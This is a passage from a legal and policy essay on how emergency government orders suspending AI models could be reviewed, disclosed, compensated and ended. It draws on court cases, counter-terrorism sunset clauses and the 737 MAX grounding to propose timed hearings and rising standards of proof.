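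If an official can sign the order alone, no one has to prepare a case and explain it to a judge who may never have seen a capability test. That could take a few hours or several days. Requiring a judge's signature brings in someone with no stake in the result. Officials would also find it harder to use the power to obtain unrelated promises, like Anthropic's in June, because they would have less to threaten a company with if they first had to persuade a court.

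A judge who hears only one side is a weak check, though. The American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance normally hears only from the government, and it has refused very few requests. I expect a judge would be similarly unlikely to refuse if officials asked at midnight to stop a model they said could close hospitals. For a short order, giving the developer a chance to respond within days matters more than who first approves it.

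That supports letting an official act before a judge rules when the order covers a single hosted model, which the developer can restore quickly. A judge should rule first when the order covers a whole company, when it restricts publication, or when the company is a prominent critic of the government. In these cases the damage from a bad order is harder to undo, or officials have a stronger motive to issue one. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge to rule first in every case.

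### Evidence about the right target

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, including work on 33 wells unconnected with the accident. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the industry, sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium that June because the government had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. Salazar's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the halt, but several of them said they did not.

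Three weeks later Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another that stopped most of the same drilling. The new version gave fuller reasons and defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of the depth of the water. Salazar lifted it in October 2010. Feldman held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his order had not forbidden a new moratorium.

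The Boeing 737 MAX suggests a better answer to Feldman's aircraft question than he allowed. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and they were right to, because all the aircraft shared a design. Before suspending several companies' models, an AI regulator should likewise be able to show that they share a flaw or a design, such as the same weights or a bypass that its testers have reproduced on each model. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion alone would not justify suspending the agents of OpenAI's competitors.

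The second moratorium is harder to judge. An agency that loses because of its reasoning should be able to try again with better reasons, since review is partly meant to produce them. But a developer gains little from winning in court if the agency can issue a nearly identical order the next day. A statute could require a judge's approval before any second order based on the same facts.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

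A developer cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is. Perez describes the order's legal basis as unstated, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog reports that the June letter to Anthropic cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. According to the essay, though, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

American courts have required the government to do more than that in other security cases. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, close to airspace where the US Navy trains. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit did not review the president's security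 judgement, but held that the government had denied Ralls due process by failing to give it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence. Judge Henderson, who later dissented in the Anthropic case, wrote the opinion.

*Ralls* does not help a developer when all the important evidence is classified. British courts require more disclosure in some cases. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered control orders, which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. It held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to a lawyer, however strong the government's secret evidence is.

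A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence withheld from the suspect and argues on the suspect's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the suspect, and so may never learn of an innocent explanation. An advocate for an AI developer would also need a technical adviser, because few lawyers would notice, for example, that a test network lacked defences that a real hospital's network has.

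In the British case most like an AI restriction, the Treasury barred British financial firms in 2009 from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck the order down in 2013. A majority held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond first, and that it had not justified singling out one bank when others posed the same risk. The judges read a secret lower-court judgment in closed session and later said it had made no difference, so officials may overestimate how much secret material adds to their case.

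Secrecy should be less of an obstacle with AI than with terrorism. A suspect who learns the secret evidence might use it to escape, but a developer needs the details of a bypass in order to close it. The main danger is that the details spread further. That suggests a different level of disclosure for each audience, as in this proposal:

| Evidence | Developer | Judge, expert panel and special advocate | Public |
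|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged capability, success rate, defences in the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working prompts and attack code | Named staff only | Yes | Not until someone has fixed the flaws |
| Test tasks not yet used | No | Yes | No |
| A rival's confidential results | Summary | Yes | Only if the rival agrees |
| Intelligence sources, whistleblowers' names | Gist of what they reported | Yes | No |

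The regulator has to hold back unused test tasks because the developer could train the model to pass them. For the hospital model, the regulator could safely publish how many simulated hospitals the model broke into and what defenses they had, without saying which software flaws the model exploited. Outside experts could then judge the company's complaint that the setup was unrealistic. Officials told Anthropic about the Fable bypass only orally, which gave its engineers little to check.

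### Is blocking a release censorship?

In *Hodel*, the justices relied on an earlier ruling that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned". If releasing a model is also a form of speech, a restriction is much harder for the government to justify. American judges presume that prior restraints, which ban expression before it takes place, are unconstitutional. If the government cites national security to stop a newspaper from publishing, it must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

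Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how far this protects AI developers. They expect courts to treat training algorithms as speech because people write and discuss them, but not to treat weights as speech, because weights only instruct a machine. Text that someone produces with a model is probably that person's speech. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably uphold a licensing system for releases as an "administrative" prior restraint if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government bore the burden of proof. These safeguards might be unnecessary if judges considered the rules content-neutral.

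The last safeguard creates a difficulty for supporters of safety cases. Bengio and colleagues want developers to prove that their most capable models are safe. If a court decided that release is speech and that the safety tests depend on content, the government might have to prove danger instead. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by writing rules about what a model can do, such as break into a defended network, rather than the opinions it expresses. But the distinction isn't always clear. As Mark and Scher acknowledge, safety training can change a model's political leanings, and a filter on instructions for biological weapons is plainly about content.

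For such filters they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. The comparison is weaker than they suggest because the justices stressed that people could still say whatever they liked independently of those groups, whereas suspending a model affects every user, nearly all of them law-abiding.

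Bans on publishing research are the hardest to defend. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication revealed similar information. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1997 that export rules on encryption software were an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because they singled out that kind of software. Neither ruling binds other courts. Still, if the NSA turned its cryptography request into a binding limit on what researchers may publish, the limit would face the same constitutional objection.

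Some scholars think the free-speech objection fails from the start. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that a model's output is nobody's protected speech, since no person chose to say it. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* disagrees and contends that most proposed limits on content would fail in court. Its examples, bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, restrict conversations. An order to stop a model from writing working attacks on hospital software is easier to defend, because the government is concerned with what the code does to a computer rather than what it tells a reader.

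The free-speech objection is strongest against what the US government has been doing. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's interventions since April amount to a licensing system in practice. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that government control over releases could be right if done well, but expects officials to do it badly. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, it had no published standard to meet, no deadline for the government's answer and no decision to appeal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a similarly informal system, in which a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books sent booksellers lists of "objectionable" ones. A formal law with the four safeguards would therefore be easier to defend against the free-speech objection than requests that companies feel unable to refuse.

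### A timed procedure

The procedure below combines these safeguards for an urgent order against one hosted model. The deadlines are proposals, and no existing law contains the whole sequence.

| When | Step | What has precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 hours | Officials call the developer, and independent experts check the test | The grand jury's role in *Mallen* | An AI panel on permanent call |
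| Hour 2 | A written order gives reasons, covers one model or feature, and preserves the evidence | Mining stop orders must state the violation and the remedy | A duty to preserve a copy of the model |
| Hour 24 | The developer receives the evidence | Access to unclassified evidence in *Ralls*; the British gist rule | The deadline, and special advocates for American companies |
| Hour 72 | A judge hears both sides, or the order lapses | The five-day limit on workplace-safety orders made without the employer | The shorter limit |
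| Day 14 | A full hearing follows repeat tests by the panel | *Mallen*, which allowed 90 days | The faster timetable |
| Day 30 | An appeal court decides | Ordinary appeals | The deadline |
| Afterwards | The developer can claim compensation | *North American Cold Storage* | A fixed scheme for AI |

If no attack is likely within weeks, the developer should get the full 24 hours to reply before any order. A company should always get a full hearing before it is excluded from the field. Mark and Scher cite *Bell v. Burson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault.

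Expert panels already hear disputes in other fields. In American nuclear licensing, they usually consist of a lawyer and two technical specialists. An AI panel would need members who do not work for the developer's competitors, and they may be hard to find because so few people have the skills. The panel should also be separate from the agency that ran the test, since otherwise its review would add no assurance beyond the agency's own approval.

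In the hospital case, the company would raise both of its objections on the first call. The panel could run the same test on a rival's model overnight and check which defences the testers had left out. If the rival did equally well, suspending one model would achieve little, and by the third day the judge could replace the suspension with a filter or lift it. If the rival failed and the network was realistic, the judge would have good reason to continue the order. The Fable directive arrived on a Friday evening, so under this timetable a judge would have heard Anthropic by Monday evening, 15 days before the controls ended.

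Short deadlines can also produce bad decisions. The justices in *Mallen* warned against excessive haste and noted that even the suspended banker had an interest in a careful decision. A small developer may not have lawyers and engineers free over a weekend, so it should be able to ask for more time.

Compensation has the weakest modern support. The Chicago inspectors risked having to pay for destroying sound poultry, but federal officials today are largely immune from lawsuits of that kind. Mark and Scher say the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation might help a developer whose model the government blocks, but they leave the question open. Such a claim would be uncertain, because in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Bank Mellat did better in Britain, where it claimed more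 than £1 billion in damages and the government settled in 2019.

A compensation scheme should treat an order as wrongful if the model could not do what the order alleged. A panel can establish this, just as a court applying the 1908 rule had to establish only whether the food was bad. Nobody can establish whether an attack would have happened without the suspension. On the earlier figures, 84.5 per cent of suspensions based on one positive test would be wrongful. If the developer's own losses were $30 million of the $60 million, the government would pay an average of about $25 million per suspension of this kind. That is a strong incentive to run a second test first, but it could also make officials too timid, so the money should come from general funds and not the regulator's budget. A developer that withheld evidence that would have cleared its model should get nothing.

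## When should an emergency restriction end?

A hearing can end a restriction that was wrong from the start. But a restriction that was justified in January may be pointless by June, because the developer has fixed the model, the hospitals have repaired their software, or a rival's model can do the same thing. Officials have little reason to notice, because the public will blame them if they lift the order and an attack follows, whereas an order that lasts too long mostly hurts the company and its customers. Legislators try to correct for this with sunset clauses, which end a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it.

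### Three things that can expire

A sunset clause can apply to the statute that grants a power, to the emergency that an official declares under it, or to an individual order. A limit on one does little to limit the others.

American export controls, the kind of law the government used against Fable 5, show that a restriction can outlast its expiry date. The Export Administration Act expired on schedule in August 2001. A few days earlier, President George W. Bush had declared a national emergency, citing the coming expiry as part of the reason, and he used his general emergency powers over the economy to keep the export rules in force. Exporters had to follow much the same rules for another 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

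A law that allows emergency restrictions needs to limit how long each order lasts, to protect the company, and how long the statute lasts, to protect everyone else. If Congress gave the FRONTIER Act a five-year sunset, a secretary might still keep one model suspended for most of that time by renewing the order. Limiting each order to 45 days would protect that developer better, but without a sunset, the power would remain available to every later president.

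### Britain's temporary law and Section 215

Bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. Eight days later Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which banned the IRA, let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers, which the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called draconian, were to last six months.

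Parliament kept renewing the temporary terrorism powers and passed new versions of the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1984 version also covered some international terrorism. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000), the last renewal, extended most of the powers for 12 months from 22 March 2000, until a permanent terrorism law took over. The renewals had some effect, since the government let the power to exclude people lapse in 1998. But most of the temporary law lasted 26 years and ended only because Parliament made similar powers permanent.

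Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it several times, most recently in late 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). In 2013, journalists revealed through a leak that the National Security Agency had been using it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, which the public had not learned from any of the renewal debates. The expiration date later gave reformers some leverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions* recounts that the powers lapsed for a day in 2015, after which Congress restored them with new limits.

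Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020 because lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms, according to EFF (2020), a digital rights group. Nobody had shown that the danger was over. After the lapse, the FBI could still use the power in investigations that had begun before the deadline, but the Department of Justice complained of "critical gaps" in new investigations. EFF replied that the intelligence agencies had reported no disruption after the 2015 lapse. That lapse lasted only one day, however, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent lapse would do.

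### Do sunsets lead to real review?

Some British debates on renewing counter-terrorism powers were short or poorly attended. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, report that in 2003 only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing it, spoke on whether to renew the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects. In 2006, 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders. A committee later spent 32 minutes on a five-year extension of the powers that had replaced those orders. Molloy and colleagues also cite an international study by John Finn, which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire, and a 1990 survey, which found that 12 American states had given up sunset reviews of their agencies, partly because of the cost and lobbying by vested interests.

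Lynch's *The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2012) compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and found that reviews often had "only muted success". In one exception, Canada's parliament refused in 2007 to extend two police powers from its 2001 terrorism law, although it brought them back in 2013. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that a sunset and an official review would make no meaningful difference to Australia's powers to detain people for questioning. Australia's parliament extended those powers more than once, but in 2020 it abolished the detention power, as the reviewer had recommended.

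Outside terrorism, sunset clauses seem to work better at ending laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, though his findings cast doubt on the idea that temporary laws lead to better regulation. Britain's main emergency powers against Covid also lapsed on schedule in March 2022, after some fairly thin debates. Politicians probably find it easier to let a power expire when the danger has visibly faded, which rarely happens with terrorism and may never happen with AI as a whole. The danger from a single model can fade, for example once hospitals finish repairing their software.

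A more worrying possibility is that sunset clauses make bad laws easier to pass. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends them and argues that critics have mistaken a correlation for a cause. Experiments can test whether there is a causal effect. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. In one experiment, 395 people could reject the policy, approve it temporarily or approve it permanently. Of these, 39 per cent rejected it, 44 per cent approved it temporarily and 18 per cent approved it permanently. When people saw only one version, calling it temporary made no significant difference.

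In another of the experiments, with 1,206 people, 59 per cent approved the policy when it was new, but 75 per cent approved extending it when it was already in force. Whether the policy had been in force for six months or five years made no significant difference. The respondents weren't legislators, and some may have assumed that an existing policy had worked. Still, if officials and judges react the same way, the first renewal of an order is already too easy, so the law should require better evidence from then on.

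### An emergency from 1979

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a short notice. President Carter declared one in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. On 3 November 2026 the president renewed the emergency for another year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. In March of the same year, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) renewed a separate emergency over Iran that dates from 1995.

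There may be good reasons for sanctions on Iran, but the president could renew the emergency every year indefinitely on the grounds that relations are "not yet normalized", without having to show that the emergency powers are achieving anything.

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives had voted on its own, as immigration law allowed, to overrule officials who had let a former student stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights in this way only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress then amended the National Emergencies Act to match, so a president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house.

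Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so if everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep an emergency going. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of two-thirds. Congress can end an emergency when the president goes along with it, as President Biden did when he signed a resolution ending the Covid emergency in 2023.

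The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants programmes under the main economic emergency law to expire each year unless Congress reapproves them. This would reverse the default, because either house could end a programme by doing nothing. For an emergency power over AI, the default probably matters more than the length of the period, because a 90-day limit is little better than no limit if the official who imposed the restriction can renew it alone.

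### Ackerman's rising majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger legislative majorities to renew an emergency the longer it lasts. His proposal, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), addressed terrorism and mass detention after September 2001. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week if the legislature is sitting and two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority could then extend it for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the following two 70 per cent, and every later period 80 per cent, so after roughly half a year just over a fifth of the legislators could block renewal.

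Ackerman expects this to change how people behave long before the last vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can support it at first, when voters are frightened, and oppose it later without looking weak. A governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the nation's only protector when the emergency depends on its rivals' votes.

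The executive would have a stronger motive to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. After an emergency lapsed, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall one step every two months, so a government could not avoid the 80 per cent rule by letting the emergency end and declaring it again the next day.

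Under South Africa's constitution, parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman admired this rule but noted that the governing party had won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely. In 2020 the government got around the rule by fighting Covid under a disaster management law, which let a minister extend the "state of disaster" a month at a time without those votes. The state of disaster lasted two years. An AI law with a strict time limit would be just as easy to avoid if officials could switch to export controls.

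Rising majorities also let a minority end a state of emergency while the danger remains, or demand unrelated favours in exchange for its votes. Ackerman replies that a large majority will agree to continue if terrorists keep striking. This is much less convincing for preemptive restriction. If the restriction works, no harm occurs, and after six quiet months it would be hard to persuade 80 per cent of legislators that the restriction is still needed.

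A legislative vote measures political support, so it is a poor way to decide whether one company should stay restricted. It could free a popular developer from a justified order or keep an unpopular one under an unjustified order. Legislators are better suited to deciding whether an emergency power should continue to exist. For individual orders, the useful part of Ackerman's idea is that continuing should get harder, which a judge can apply by requiring more proof at each renewal.

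### Ending on a date, or when someone proves it is safe

Poland's constitution sets a fixed limit on states of emergency. The president can declare one for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, for up to 60 more. Ackerman objects that this limit tempts a government to break the law if the danger outlasts it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration took the opposite approach with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The agency grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and set no date for its return. That December its head, Steve Dickson, complained that Boeing was pursuing an unrealistic schedule. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after 20 months, once it had approved specific fixes. Airlines had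 to install software that compares two sensors, change some wiring, retrain their pilots and test each aircraft in flight before it carried passengers again.

This worked because investigators had found a cause, Boeing could fix it, and regulators could check the fix. European and Chinese regulators did their own checks and cleared the aircraft later than the American agency did, in January and December 2021 respectively. But the approvals covered only the faults that regulators had examined. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, for reasons unrelated to the sensor.

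An AI developer can sometimes meet this kind of condition. Anthropic's new classifier targeted a specific bypass, and the government could test it. But no developer could promise that nobody will ever bypass its safeguards, and an official could keep adding conditions. The order should therefore name the fault and the test that would show the developer has fixed it, and the regulator should need a judge's permission to add anything later.

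The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency close a factory quickly, but the agency has to persuade a judge to keep it closed. If pollution poses an "imminent and substantial endangerment" and a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can order the factory to stop at once. The order lasts up to 60 days. If the agency sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows it.

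In May 2021 the agency used this power to stop the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with droplets of oil. The agency sued on 12 July, just before the 60 days ran out. The company, which had already announced that it was closing the refinery indefinitely, filed for bankruptcy the same day. It was in financial trouble before the order, so the order may not have caused the bankruptcy. But a weak company can fail within 60 days, and a small AI developer with one product might too.

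A restriction on an AI model can also become pointless while the model is still as dangerous as before. If a rival releases an equally capable model during a suspension, renewing the order may no longer prevent enough harm to justify the burden it imposes.

### An illustrative schedule

Perez finds that none of the seven binding AI rules fully specifies when a system may restart after a stop, and describes Fable 5's staged return as the kind of structured reopening that such rules almost entirely omit. The schedule below illustrates how a rule could fill that gap for a hosted model like the one in the hospital case. No legislature has adopted it. The schedule begins after the first hearings, and a judge must approve each renewal.

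| Date | Longest renewal | What the government must prove | Example of enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 (first expiry) | 30 days | The model is more likely than not to be dangerous | Two independent positive tests (62% chance of danger) |
| Day 60 | 30 days | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | Three independent positive tests (94%), one of them on a defended network |
| Days 90, 120 and 150 | 30 days each | The same, and that the developer's fix has failed | Testers reproduce the original attack despite the fix |
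| Day 180 | None | The emergency order ends | An ordinary lawsuit, in which a court may keep the model offline |

At each renewal, the government would also have to show that a filter would not be enough and that the suspension still prevents a worthwhile share of the harm. The last row avoids Ackerman's objection to the Polish rule because the government can still act against a real danger after day 180, but only under ordinary law.

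The percentages come from the test in the earlier example, which flagged 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones. If the regulator suspended all 116, about 16 dangerous and 10 harmless models would remain suspended after the first expiry, and about 15 dangerous and 1 harmless after the second. The rising standard would free 97 of the 98 harmless models, but also three or four of the 18 dangerous ones.

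Those three or four are a serious problem, and a regulator could reduce their number by running another test when results conflict. One positive and one negative result from this test cancel out, returning the chance that the model is dangerous to the original 2 per cent. The schedule also depends on the tests being independent. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 49 harmless models would remain suspended after day 30 instead of 10.

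A developer that believes it has fixed the named fault should not have to wait for the suspension to expire. It could ask the expert panel to check the fix, and the panel would have seven days to answer. If the panel did not answer, the model would enter the first stage of its return, so that officials could not prolong a suspension by staying silent.

In the hospital case, vetted hospital security staff might get the model back first, with a filter blocking help with attacks on medical software. Identified business customers could follow a week later, and the public a week after that. The filter would come off once most hospitals had installed the repairs, or after three months unless the regulator showed it was still needed. If testers found a new bypass, access would go back one stage, and a full suspension would need a new order with its own evidence. If the original order lapsed for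 lack of proof, everyone could get the model back at once. The regulator could still ask separately for a filter, which would need less evidence.

If a rival's model reached the same capability and stayed on sale, the government would have two weeks to restrict both models or justify treating them differently. This rule would make it harder to single out a critic. But it would also give officials a reason to extend a bad order to a second company, so the order against the rival should require its own evidence.

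The schedule would not work for a developer that wants to publish its model's weights. If a judge is a day late in renewing an order against publication, the developer can publish, and no court can recall the copies. A hosted model switched on during a similar lapse can be switched off again. An order against publication should therefore stay in force for a few extra days when the government has applied for renewal on time, as a Clean Air Act order does. The extension has to be short, and only a judge should be able to lengthen it, because a ban on publishing may also be a ban on speech.
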